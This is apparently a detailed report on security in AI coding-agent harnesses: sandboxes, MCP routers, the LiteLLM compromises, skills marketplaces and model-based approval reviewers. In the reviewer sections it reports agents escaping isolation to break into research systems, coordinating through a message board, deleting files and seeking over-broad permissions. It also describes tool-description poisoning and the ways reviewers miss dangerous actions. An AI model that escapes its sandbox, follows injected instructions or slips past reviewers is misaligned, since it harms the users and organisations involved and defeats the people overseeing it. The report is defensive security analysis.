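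Codex's list of permitted commands was also weak, reducing attack success only from 95% to 80%, while Claude Code's reduced it from 100% to 23%. A buyer who turned on Codex's list but left its sandbox off would have had little protection, even though the sandbox was one of the best available.

These tests used only one model, and a model better at noticing suspicious instructions might have carried out fewer of the attacks. The attackers also wrote their attacks in advance and did not adapt them to each defence, so determined attackers might succeed more often. The large differences between settings are probably more reliable than the exact percentages.

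### Do better models need less harness?

If better models could work with a very small harness, the growth of 2026 might turn out to be temporary. Mini-SWE-Agent has long been the main evidence for this idea. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that it scored 52.8% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 76.8% with the later Claude Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs for agents to fix. The survey also found that the model makers' own harnesses were typically only 2–4 percentage points ahead of the best open-source ones. Both Claude models are now out of date, but their scores showed that a simple loop could capture most of the improvement in a model.

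Newer results are mostly consistent with this. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and Mini-SWE-Agent, then repeated the runs without changing anything. Switching harnesses changed the result on about as many tasks as rerunning the same harness. Where they had enough data to bound the difference between two harnesses, it was at most 2–5 points. But OpenCode was 8–9 points behind with one model and 14 ahead with another, so some harnesses suit some models, though none was best overall. Costs varied more, in some cases by a factor of three or four.

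Harness design can still matter a lot when a model can read only a little text at a time. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, limited a model to 20,480 tokens at a time, roughly 15,000 words. With a harness that shortened old tool results and stepped in when the agent repeated itself, the model solved 72 of 169 tasks, compared with 43 using a harness that did neither. Three other models also improved. But some current models can read up to a million tokens, so this result applies mainly to small models or very long jobs.

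Gertler and colleagues cite another benchmark, on which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 12% in Cursor and 2% in OpenCode. With only 50 tasks, that is six successes against one. Vats and Golev (2026) also used 50 tasks in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*. They tested three harnesses with two models and found that each harness tended to fail in its own way, whichever model it ran. For example, OpenCode tended to sit idle until time ran out, while OpenHands often reached its step limit. This suggests that a harness can cause failures as well as prevent them.

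Developers have removed some code as models improved. Mistral Vibe had an editing tool that helped the model when it misquoted the text to be replaced. Its developers deleted that tool between April and July, and the new one requires an exact match. OpenHands cut its methods of shortening long conversations from ten to three. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) cites evidence that some aids can become less useful, or even harmful, with stronger models.

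But Mistral Vibe grew by 77% in the same quarter. As Barbaste and colleagues point out, most of the code in commercial harnesses does not help the model finish tasks. It provides interfaces, plugins, company-wide settings and safety checks, which people will still want when models are better. Even Mini-SWE-Agent now has a time limit and a rule for stopping after too many malformed replies. The evidence suggests that better models need less help with coding, but their harnesses won't necessarily shrink.

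Better models have not removed the need for protection either. Liu, in *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, a report for the United Nations University, lists problems that persisted as models improved, including mishandled passwords and vulnerability to prompt injection. In July 2026, during internal tests of hacking ability, OpenAI's models got past their isolation and broke into some of the company's own research systems and those of other organisations. Gertler and colleagues report that OpenAI then built a test of models' tendency to do this. In early experiments, replacing the research setup with a production harness and prompt could reduce that tendency more than a hundredfold. OpenAI changed the harness and the prompt together, so the result doesn't separate the effect of enforced limits from that of better instructions.

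A small harness without a sandbox can have a larger TCB than a million-line harness inside a well-configured one. Barbaste and colleagues print a complete harness of about 90 lines and suggest, without having tested it, that it would match Mini-SWE-Agent's scores. It gives the model a shell but has no sandbox or permission checks, because they left those for each developer to choose. If someone runs it unchanged on a laptop, every command the model writes has all the user's permissions. The TCB for a rule about the user's files then includes every program the model might start and every script it might write.

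The two approaches work better together. Mini-SWE-Agent can already run its commands in a container or in Bubblewrap, which leaves about 5,000 lines of harness to trust, along with the sandbox and the kernel. A careful reviewer could read the harness in a few days. Liu and Han's results suggest that the agent would usually lose little coding ability with this setup, but the user would have to do without most of the features that made Codex grow.

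## Tool routers, connectors and plugin marketplaces

A sandbox such as a container can keep a coding agent away from the user's files, but many jobs need outside services such as a bug tracker or a database. Agents often reach these services through a tool router, which passes on their requests and may hold the passwords for them. The router usually runs outside the agent's sandbox, so the sandbox doesn't limit the damage from a flaw in the router.

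Many of these connections use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard introduced in November 2024 for linking language-model applications to outside tools and data. A program called an MCP server offers tools for the harness to use. Eight of the eleven harnesses that Barbaste and colleagues studied support MCP. Pi's developers reject it and tell users to "build CLI tools with READMEs", meaning command-line programs with written instructions.

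### One tool call, step by step

In the earlier example, a coding agent reports a bug. At the start of the session, the router requests a list of tools from the bug tracker's MCP server. The server returns each tool's name, a description in plain English and a list of arguments, and the harness adds these to the model's input. When the model later calls the "create issue" tool, the router checks that the arguments have the right form, and perhaps that the agent is allowed to write to the project, before it attaches the stored token. It may also log the exchange when it passes back the tracker's reply.

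The router is in the TCB for a different rule at each stage, and sometimes another component can take over the job.

| What the router does | Rule that depends on it | What would remove that dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Passes on descriptions | The model sees only descriptions that someone has approved | The harness compares each one with an approved copy |
| Checks arguments | The agent may write only to project A | The tracker issues a token that works only for project A |
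| Holds the token | Nobody else may use the token | Nothing, while the router holds it |
| Returns the reply | The model sees the tracker's real reply | The tracker signs replies and the harness checks the signatures |
| Keeps logs | The body of the report stays confidential | Nothing, if the router can read the body |

Researchers disagree about whether the model itself belongs in the TCB. Dehghantanha and Homayoun's *SoK*, a survey of attacks on AI agents, includes the model's weights and main instructions, along with the software that validates arguments and stores secrets. *AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) leaves the model out because its checks run outside the model and ignore any claim the model makes about being authorised. Whether the model belongs depends on the rule being enforced. If the rule is that the agent may write only to project A, a tracker token limited to that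 project will block a misled model from writing to project B. But if the rule is that the bug report must be accurate, compliance depends on the model.

### Poisoned descriptions and tools that change

A user may see only a tool's name and a short summary, while the model receives the full description. A currency converter's description could include an instruction to read a private file first and pass its contents as an extra argument. If the model follows it, the file's contents leave through a call the user has permitted. Gertler and colleagues note that treating tool descriptions as trusted makes this kind of poisoning possible. The converter's code may be harmless, so a reviewer who reads only the code would find nothing wrong. The model may also act on the description without calling the tool, because the description stays in its context throughout the session.

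A tool can also change after a user has approved it. Gertler and colleagues describe an attack called a "rug pull", in which the changed tool keeps the trust that the original earned. Microsoft's certification of CrowdStrike's sensor had a similar gap because it did not cover files that arrived later. A harness can store a fingerprint of each tool's description and ask the user to approve the tool again if the description changes. But if the tool runs on someone else's server, its owner can change the code without changing the description, and the harness cannot detect the change.

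Narrower approvals are one partial remedy. In AGATE, an approval applies to one session and one exact set of arguments, and it expires after a set time or number of uses. If the recipient of a message changes, the agent needs a new approval. An altered tool could still misuse a call the user had just approved, but it could not use a permission granted months earlier.

Replies are a third way for misleading text to reach the model. Gertler and colleagues cite a reported flaw in a connection between the code editor Cursor and Supabase, a database service. The connection treated text from users like trusted commands, so instructions in that text could act on the database with the agent's permissions, even if a router had delivered the text correctly.

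### The mcp-remote flaw

Early MCP applications could connect only to servers on the same machine. A small program called mcp-remote let them use remote servers by relaying messages. When a server required a login, it sent the address of its login page, and mcp-remote opened that address in the user's browser.

On 9 July 2025 the security company JFrog announced a flaw in mcp-remote that let a malicious server run programs on a user's machine by sending it a specially written address. According to JFrog's *Critical RCE Vulnerability in mcp-remote* (2025), an attacker could run any command on Windows. On macOS and Linux, the attacker could start programs but had less control over what they did. Users who connected to a legitimate server without encryption were also at risk, because someone on the same local network could replace the server's messages.

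JFrog rated the mcp-remote flaw 9.6 out of 10. It affected versions 0.0.5 to 0.1.15, and the maintainer fixed it in 0.1.16. Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-28894* (2025) puts the number of affected downloads at about 437,000, though one person or automated system can account for many of them. The official record, MITRE's *OS command injection in mcp-remote when connecting to untrusted MCP servers* (2025), listed no exploitation on the day of the announcement.

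The attack happened during login, so a more cautious model would not have prevented it. As in eight of the browser flaws from 2008, trusted code had passed unchecked input to the operating system. By July 2025, Cursor and some other applications had begun to connect to remote servers directly. Their users could remove mcp-remote and its maintainer from their TCBs, but the applications now had to handle the same login safely.

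### Two compromises of LiteLLM in 2026

LiteLLM is an open-source router that gives programs a single way to call more than 100 language models. It can also route MCP tools. Many companies run it as a shared gateway that holds their keys for OpenAI, Anthropic and other providers. Attackers put malicious code into its official releases twice in 2026.

| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 24 March | 21 October |
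| Malicious versions | 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | 1.107.0 |
| Time on PyPI, the public index of Python packages | 40 minutes or 2 hours 32 minutes | About 1 hour 45 minutes |
| Downloads | 47,000 or 119,000 | About 49,000 |
| Official Docker images | Safe | Malicious |

The March attackers got in through a security scanner. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, explain that LiteLLM's build system ran a scanner called Trivy without pinning its version, and someone had compromised Trivy. The scanner ran in the same environment as the release process, which kept long-lived passwords there. The attackers apparently used these passwords to upload their own versions of LiteLLM directly to PyPI. LiteLLM's developers had added the scanner to make releases safer, but this also added it to the TCB of everyone who installed those releases.

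The malware looked for SSH keys, cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) reports that version 1.82.8 ran it whenever any Python program started, even if the program didn't use LiteLLM. On machines that managed groups of containers, the malware also tried to read every stored secret and install itself on every machine in the group.

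FutureSearch discovered the attack because an MCP plugin in Cursor had installed LiteLLM as a dependency. A mistake in the malware made it start copies of itself until the computer crashed. *LiteLLM Hack* (Willison, 2026) quotes an analysis that found 2,337 packages depending on LiteLLM, 88% of which would have accepted a malicious version. People who had never heard of LiteLLM could therefore have it in their TCB.

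The sources disagree about the scale of the March attack. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the packages were available for about 40 minutes, and the analysis quoted by Willison counted 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours 32 minutes and more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI runs the index, so its figures are probably more reliable. LiteLLM warned anyone who had installed the package in the first five hours or so. SOCRadar's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) estimates that the wider campaign may have exposed more than 2,500 organisations, 95% of them before the PyPI uploads, but SOCRadar did not confirm that they were victims.

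LiteLLM paused its releases, replaced its passwords and rebuilt its release process with separate environments for each job. Version 1.83.0 was the first release from the new process. LiteLLM also began signing its Docker images so that users could check where the images came from.

The malicious LiteLLM release in October had a genuine signature. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that in May the company accidentally published the master key to an internal tool for running AI agents. Staff removed the file but did not revoke the key, and in October an attacker used it to get a token that controlled all of LiteLLM's code repositories. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) counts three stolen tokens in all, and *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) says the attacker used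 stolen tokens both to submit the malicious code and to approve it. LiteLLM's own system then built, signed and published the release.

A signature shows which system produced a release, so that system and everyone who can give it instructions stay in the TCB. In this case that included the company's internal agent tool. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* that the October malware also took model providers' keys from the router's database. Martin reports that within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing which AI models the stolen Amazon credentials could reach. LiteLLM withdrew the release and replaced its signing key, and in November it stopped relying on a stored signing key.

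PyPI recommends that users wait a few days before installing new versions, and a three-day wait would have avoided both attacks. But waiting also delays security fixes. After the March attack, LiteLLM advised users to stay on version 1.82.6 or earlier, or move to a later verified release. Both 1.82.6 and the clean 1.83.0 had a flaw in the code that checks users' keys, which LiteLLM fixed in 1.83.7. Users therefore need a way to install urgent fixes early, but an attacker could try to disguise malware as an urgent fix.

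### Skills and plugin marketplaces

A skill is a folder of instructions, often with scripts, that shows an agent how to do a particular job. Nine of the eleven harnesses support skills, and eight support MCP. Barbaste and colleagues found that four of the harnesses can install skills from online registries. Codex has a marketplace for plugins, which can come from GitHub or another web address. The researchers also cite an audit of published skills that found security problems like those of app stores.

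Skills combine the risks of descriptions and code. The model reads the instructions, and the scripts run with whatever permissions the harness gives them. A remote MCP tool normally can't access the user's files unless it misleads the agent, but a skill's script can access them directly if it runs outside a sandbox.

Hermes assigns each skill a trust level, scans it before installation and can quarantine it. OpenClaw requires approval and checks where a skill came from. These measures should catch some careless attacks. A scanner can detect a command that deletes files much more easily than it can detect advice that would mislead a model.

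Installing one skill can also add other software to the TCB. Codex can install the MCP servers that a skill needs, and may not ask first. OpenCode looks for skills in Claude Code's folder, so a user might install a skill in Claude Code because a sandbox will contain its scripts, then run the same scripts through OpenCode, which has no sandbox.

Agents write some skills themselves. After Hermes completes a task, a second agent can use the record of that task to write a new skill or revise an old one. If the task involved a malicious web page, some of the page's instructions might end up in the skill and affect later sessions. Gemini CLI puts its proposed changes in an inbox for a person to review, which is safer as long as the person reads them.

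### Omnigent: a layer above the harnesses

Databricks, a data-processing company, released Omnigent in June 2026. It runs other companies' harnesses, including Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, and can have one delegate work to another. Barbaste and colleagues count about a million lines in the project, about 312,000 of them production Python. Omnigent leaves file editing to the harnesses. Much of what it adds is for controlling them: a sandbox, shared policies and a credential proxy.

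The credential proxy keeps real tokens out of the sandbox. The agent gets a placeholder and uses it like a real token. When the agent contacts the bug tracker, the proxy intercepts the request, checks that the tracker is on the list of permitted hosts and replaces the placeholder with the real token. Codex has a similar proxy.

When a proxy substitutes the real token into an agent's requests, a hijacked agent can't steal the token, although it can still send harmful requests through the proxy while it is running. The harness and its plugins are therefore no longer in the TCB for the rule that nobody may steal the token. The proxy has to decrypt the agent's traffic to make the substitution, so it joins the TCB for rules about keeping that traffic confidential.

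Omnigent's policies can come from an administrator, an agent's configuration or a single session. Omnigent applies them through each harness's hooks, which are points where the harness runs outside code before it acts. If a check fails to run, Omnigent blocks the action. But a hook works only if the harness calls it every time, so the harness remains in the TCB for any rule that Omnigent enforces this way.

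The protection also varies between harnesses, so a single rule that an administrator writes for all of them holds more reliably on some than on others. Omnigent runs Claude Code inside Omnigent's own sandbox but relies on Codex's built-in one. It connects to harnesses through 23 adapters, and its developers had verified the declared abilities of only four in live tests.

Omnigent's main example is Polly, an agent that assigns coding work to several harnesses and must have each result reviewed by a harness from a different company. This rule looks stronger than it is, because it appears only in Polly's instructions. The software limits how much work Polly can hand out but doesn't check who does the review, so the rule depends on a language model following its prompt.

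### When a central router is worth having

A central router can limit what each agent can do. LiteLLM's v1.83.3-stable release let administrators choose a subset of a server's tools and set permissions for it, and v1.100.0 enforces such subsets for teams and individual users. For example, an agent that only reports bugs doesn't need access to a tool that deletes projects. A company that uses a router can also revoke a token in one place.

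Suppose ten developers each keep three tokens on their laptops, and each laptop has an independent 5% chance of being broken into in a year (all figures are invented). On average they lose 1.5 tokens a year, with a 40% chance of at least one break-in. If a router holds all 30 tokens instead and has a 2% chance of a break-in each year, the average loss falls to 0.6 tokens, but a break-in exposes all 30. In this simple model, the router reduces the average loss whenever it is less likely to be broken into than a laptop, however many tokens it holds.

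The router may be hard to keep safer than a laptop, because attackers have more to gain from it and its developers keep adding features. The release that introduced restricted toolsets also added a skills marketplace and an option to let requests through when a safety check fails. Version 1.100.0 added 242 models. As with coding harnesses, much of this code does not help protect tokens, but it becomes part of the TCB if it runs in the process that holds them.

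Some of LiteLLM's flaws undermined the benefits of having a router. In March 2026, LiteLLM reported that a feature for running custom safety checks could copy users' secret keys into its logs. Until version 1.83.6, anyone with a valid LiteLLM key could make the router run commands through its MCP features. A company might have given an agent such a key to limit what the agent could do, but the agent could have used the key to attack the machine that held everyone's tokens.

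For one developer with two services, tokens that the services themselves restrict are probably safer than a router, because they add no software. A company with hundreds of agents has more reason to use a router, especially if some services issue only broad tokens. The company would do better to keep the tokens in a small, separate process, as Murray and colleagues did with Xen's domain builder, so that a flaw in the marketplace or the model catalogue doesn't expose them.

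## Monitors and approval reviewers built from language models

A token that works for only one project keeps an agent out of the others, but the agent can still do things inside that project that the user never wanted. At first, harness developers required the user to approve each risky action. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic added language models to review these actions in the user's place. Anthropic launched its reviewer as an option in March and made it the default for new Claude Code sessions on most subscription plans in August.

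### Why approval prompts work badly

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code, the company's own product. Anthropic gives no dates or sample size for this figure. Its earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the rate at 93%.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people approve without reading, because most requests are harmless. Codex's model reviewer approves about 99% of requests. An experiment gives better evidence. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. At one point in each session, the software replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Claude Code's reviewer blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). The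 testers caught only six that the reviewer missed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the total blocked to 943, or 89.6%.

Anthropic sells the product that did well. The testers also had none of their own files at stake, so developers at work may be more careful. But testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Low stakes don't explain that decline, unless the people with long sessions were less careful from the start.

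Many users have stopped reading prompts. In June 2026, 48% of active Claude Code command-line users had a rule that let it run any shell command, or any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports similar rules among OpenAI's own staff. For these users, the alternative to a model reviewer is often no review. According to OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux, quoted in Willison (2026), reports of GPT-5.6 deleting users' files by mistake most often involved users who had given Codex full access, with neither a sandbox nor a reviewer.

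Fixed rules avoid the problem of reviewer fatigue, but they can't account for what the user meant. Someone at Anthropic once asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and it tried to assign a role with full control of the cloud account. An administrator might need that role for another task, so a rule against it would sometimes block legitimate work. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to comment on one issue in GitLab, a service for managing code. The agent should be able to open that issue and write in the comment box, but do nothing else in the user's account. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent no longer needs to write there. Because the right permissions change with each request, no developer could have written that policy in advance.

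### How Claude Code's reviewer works

Claude Code first applies the user's "deny" and "ask" rules. It then handles the remaining actions in three ways:

1. It allows tools that can't change anything, such as file search, and anything that the user's narrow "allow" rules cover. It sets aside very broad rules, such as one that allows every Python program.
2. It allows edits to files in the project, because the user can check them with version control.
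3. It sends everything else to the reviewer, including shell commands, web requests and calls to external tools.

The reviewer works in two stages. In the first, a model is instructed to block if in doubt and gives a one-word answer. If it blocks the action, the model gets the same material again in the second stage and writes out its reasoning before deciding. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the second stage cut the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%. On a separate set of dangerous actions, it raised the share missed from 6.6% to 17%.

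The reviewer model receives the user's messages, the agent's tool calls, and a list of more than twenty kinds of action to block. Anthropic leaves out the agent's explanations, which might persuade the reviewer to approve a bad action, and tool results, which might contain an attacker's instructions. When Anthropic included them, the reviewer became worse at stopping agents that went beyond their instructions. A version that received only the tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but also blocked actions users had plainly asked for.

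When the reviewer blocks an action, the harness gives the agent the reason, and the agent usually finds a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user, or ends the run if the agent is running unattended. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, a session starts with manual approval if automatic review is unavailable.

### How Codex's Guardian works

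Guardian, which OpenAI also calls Auto-review, has a narrower job because Codex runs its commands in a sandbox, where actions need no review. The agent must request permission to run a command or edit a file outside the sandbox, or to reach a blocked network address, and Guardian answers instead of the user. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions at OpenAI, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. Guardian approved all but seven of the other 720. The agent found another way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

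According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, Guardian receives the exact request and a shortened transcript. The transcript includes the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and relevant tool calls with their results, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. Guardian can also look up missing facts with read-only commands, though it rarely does. OpenAI gives its reviewer some of the material that Anthropic removes. The extra material helps Guardian check, for example, whether the agent found a job number in a database or made it up, but it also exposes Guardian to more text that an attacker may have written.

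Guardian's verdict can include a risk level and an assessment of whether the user authorised the action. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that low-risk and medium-risk actions can go ahead if the policy allows them. High-risk actions also need enough authorisation from the user, and Guardian refuses critical-risk ones. Codex doesn't run the action if it can't build the prompt, run the review or read the verdict. It also blocks the action after a timeout, but tells the agent that a timeout doesn't prove the action is dangerous. Codex interrupts the agent after three refusals in a row, or after ten in the last 50 reviews.

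### Published error rates

| Reviewer | Test | Dangerous cases missed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 52 real actions that went beyond the user's request | 17% |
| Claude Code | 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 5.7% |
| Claude Code | The 1,053 commands in the study with testers | 11% |
| Codex | Synthetic actions that went beyond the user's request | 9.7% |
| Codex | Synthetic prompt injections of three kinds | 0.7% |
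| Codex | MonitoringBench, a test of monitors (hard version) | 3.9% |

The companies used different tests, so the table doesn't show which reviewer is better. Claude Code's 17% comes from so few cases that the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the reviewer's instructions, but every rewording did more harm than good.

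Two of Codex's figures look better than they should. On MonitoringBench, Guardian gets credit for a whole run if it would refuse any action in it, even if it misses others. The 0.7% figure for prompt injection leaves out attacks that delete or tamper with data. Including them raises the rate to 9.8%, although OpenAI says most of the missed cases were not serious enough to refuse. Codex also refused 0.9% of a sample of requests that OpenAI's staff had approved. OpenAI treats this as a measure of inconvenience, but some of the refusals may have been right, because people approve requests so readily.

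Anthropic has since improved its reviewer with help from Apollo Research, an AI safety company that inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. In response, Anthropic mainly gave the reviewer more information, such as whether a code repository is public. Apollo then tested the improved reviewer on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. It caught about half of the attacks that the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those that the earlier version had caught. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

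Anthropic also commissioned a comparison from Trajectory Labs, a testing company. None of the company's prompt injections succeeded against three Claude models with the reviewer on, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with Guardian on. The difference comes mainly from the models, because only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with no reviewer. With full access and no Guardian, 19.03% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of the drop to 5.83% may be due to Codex's sandbox, which full access turns off. OpenAI had released a newer version of Guardian by the time Anthropic published the results.

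### A trusted component that nobody can fully inspect

If a dangerous action runs whenever the reviewer approves it, the reviewer is in the TCB for the rule against that action. Christodorescu and colleagues explain why a language model makes a poor reference monitor. It may block 99% of forbidden requests, but attackers can exploit the other 1%. Nobody can give a proof that it always enforces the policy, like the one the seL4 team produced for its kernel. Attackers can also use optimisation methods to search for inputs that look harmless but produce the wrong verdict. Christodorescu and colleagues compare this to building memory protection on a processor that only sometimes prevents data from running as code, and they think provable defences on such a base may be impossible.

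The code around the model can limit the damage from a reviewer's mistakes. Suppose a reviewer misses 1% of dangerous requests and each attempt is independent. An agent that makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. If the harness stops the agent after three refusals in a row, the chance falls to 3%. With the 7% miss rate from Apollo's tests, it is 20%. Real attempts are not independent, since a reviewer may make the same mistake each time or refuse every version of a request. But a simple counter, which anyone can inspect, makes an unreliable reviewer much more useful.

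OpenAI publishes Guardian's instructions, but another model might give different verdicts when following them. When the companies described their reviewers, Anthropic's ran on Sonnet 4.6 and OpenAI's Guardian ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking. If either company changes the model, it needs to measure the error rates again. The change may well be an improvement, since OpenAI found that stronger models were better at recognising both risks and users' intentions.

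Zou, Guo and colleagues ran into this problem in *AgentKernel* (2026) when they designed a security layer to control an agent's access to models, tools and storage. When the agent calls a tool, fixed rules check the call. If the rules can't settle the matter, a language model judges whether the action fits the user's goal. The layer then uses eBPF to limit the files and network addresses that the tool and any program it starts can reach. Another model filters outside material before the agent reads it.

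The paper's formal list of TCB components includes the Linux kernel's eBPF system but neither of these models. Zou and colleagues correct this in their discussion of limitations. They place both models inside the TCB, because the models' decisions affect what the agent reads and does, and write that the TCB "has not been minimized". They ask whether better rules and kernel enforcement could make the reviewing model unnecessary, but had not yet tested the design under realistic conditions. The kernel enforcement may also need work, because eBPF's verifier has had many errors.

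The reviewing model is outside AgentKernel's TCB for one important rule, which is that each agent must stay within a signed limit on its permissions. Later decisions can "deny within this envelope but never grant beyond it", so a wrong approval can't take the agent past that limit.

### Reviewers that can only refuse

The same idea works with an ordinary sandbox. Suppose the sandbox permits a set of actions B and the reviewer approves a set R. If every action needs permission from both, the agent can perform only the actions in both sets, B ∩ R. A reviewer that approves everything leaves the agent with B, the same as having no reviewer. The reviewer's verdicts are therefore outside the TCB for the rule that the agent must stay within B.

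Guardian has more power than this. The agent can do anything the sandbox permits (S), plus anything it asks to do outside the sandbox (E) that Guardian approves (R), or S ∪ (E ∩ R). If Guardian approved everything, the agent could do all of S and E. OpenAI calls Guardian "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", which is fair if a person would otherwise have answered the same requests. But if the rule is that the agent must not change files outside the project, Guardian is in the TCB because it can approve such changes, and it would not be if Codex refused all requests to make them.

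A user can limit Claude Code's reviewer to refusing actions by running the whole harness in a container that holds only the project and no valuable passwords. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* recommended isolated environments when the reviewer launched, because the reviewer could still allow some risky actions. OpenHands applies a similar principle to its risk checks. Barbaste and colleagues found in its source code that it can combine ratings from several checkers, including the agent's own model, and act on the highest, so one mistaken low rating can't cancel another checker's high one.

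A refuse-only reviewer is safe to add only if B stays the same. A company that adds a reviewer may then give its agents network access or a more powerful token. If it relies on the reviewer to prevent misuse of that access, the reviewer is back in the TCB even though it can still only refuse. Zou and colleagues present broader permissions as a benefit of stronger enforcement. This makes sense for limits that the kernel enforces, but much less for those that depend on a model's verdict. OpenAI gives better advice for Guardian, recommending narrow exceptions to the sandbox if too many routine actions need review.

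The boundary also has to hold, and it failed in OpenAI's hacking tests of July 2026. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how the supposedly isolated agents coordinated their attack through a shared message board.

### What a refuse-only reviewer can still harm

A reviewer can stop legitimate work. If it blocks the second half of a database change, the agent may leave the database in a worse state than before. A reviewer outage can also interrupt an agent that nobody is watching. In April 2026 Anthropic fixed an error that made Claude Code report that the model for automatic review was "temporarily unavailable". Refusing actions when the reviewer fails is the secure choice, but customers' work then depends on a security component, as it did with CrowdStrike's software.

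Reviewers also need information about what the agent is doing, and some of it may be confidential. Guardian can receive the contents of files the agent has read, and Codex keeps its review transcripts on the user's disk by default. The code that collects and stores this material is in the TCB for a rule about who may read it, even if the reviewer can't approve anything. The same is true of logs outside the review process. In June 2026 Anthropic added the model's replies to the activity logs that Claude Code can produce. Companies that already logged users' prompts would start logging replies too when they upgraded, unless they changed a setting.

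The effect on users' vigilance is harder to measure. Anthropic admits that its reviewer is "arguably a regression" for people who check every action carefully, and still recommends that they review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with automatic review. This suggests that typical users are safer with the reviewer, but users chose their own settings, and those who choose automatic review may do different work.

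False alarms could make users less careful. If 10 of 10,000 actions were dangerous (an invented figure), Claude Code at its early error rates would block about 8 of them, miss about 2, and mistakenly block about 40 safe actions. Five out of six blocks would be false alarms, and users might learn to override them. But a reviewer also leaves fewer decisions for people to make. In OpenAI's example, the user had three requests to review instead of 720, which leaves much more time to read each one. Anthropic's users reject 39% of Claude's proposed plans, so they seem to pay attention when a question is worth asking.

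### The ordinary code a reviewer depends on

Even a perfect model would need ordinary code to give it the right information and act on its verdicts.

| Code | Its job | Possible result of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Routing | Sends the right actions to the reviewer | A dangerous action runs without review |
| Transcript assembly | Records who wrote each message | The reviewer mistakes other text for the user's consent |
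| Parsing | Turns the model's answer into a decision | The harness treats a refusal as an approval |
| Execution | Runs what the reviewer approved | Something else runs |
| Logging | Keeps a reliable record | Nobody can reconstruct what happened |
| Alert delivery | Gets a warning to someone who can act | The agent continues unchecked |

Developers have already found problems in several of these places. Anthropic acknowledges that its list of "allow" rules to ignore is incomplete, so some actions may never reach the reviewer. In June 2026 it added an option to send every shell command for review, which should close most of the gap for commands but requires more calls to the model.

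The reviewer judges consent partly from the user's messages, so it matters how the transcript is assembled. When one Claude agent delegates work to another, the first agent's instructions replace the user's messages in the second agent's transcript. Everything the second agent does could then look authorised, so Anthropic reviews the task before the first agent hands it over. In July 2026 Anthropic also changed the notices about background tasks in Claude Code's transcripts to state that no person has given any input. The change is meant to prevent fabricated approvals from taking effect.

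Parsing is easier to get right if the model can give only a few answers. Hermes has an optional reviewer that must approve, deny or escalate a request in at most 16 tokens. Codex requires the model's answer to follow a strict format and refuses the action if it doesn't.

Logs need protection from the agents they describe. Collab365's *Claude Code blocks agents from wrecking session files and running blind deletes* reports that Anthropic added a rule in July against tampering with session transcripts. Storing the log under an account that the agent's commands can't use would be a stronger protection, because the operating system would enforce it.

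Some alerts go only to another model. When Claude Code detects a likely prompt injection in a web page or file, it adds a warning to the text that the agent reads. It does the same when a second agent returns work that looks suspicious. The first agent can ignore these warnings, so they reduce the risk but don't enforce anything. Since June, Claude Code has also shown users the reasons for its reviewer's refusals.

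The most direct evidence of a fault comes from *Approval Laundering* (2026), which found that what Claude Code ran could differ from what the user had approved. Codex limits one version of this problem. When a user overrides a refusal, the override covers only that exact action, for one retry, and Guardian reviews the action again. A short program can reliably compare the text of two actions. But the same text can have a different effect if the files or programs it refers to have changed, so the agent still needs a sandbox.

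## Small trusted cores for agents: designs and test results

Because model reviewers are unreliable, several research groups let the model propose actions but use ordinary code with fixed rules to decide which ones run. People can read this code and sometimes prove properties of it. How much this helps depends on what else has to work for the code's decisions to be enforced.

### CaMeL: planning before reading

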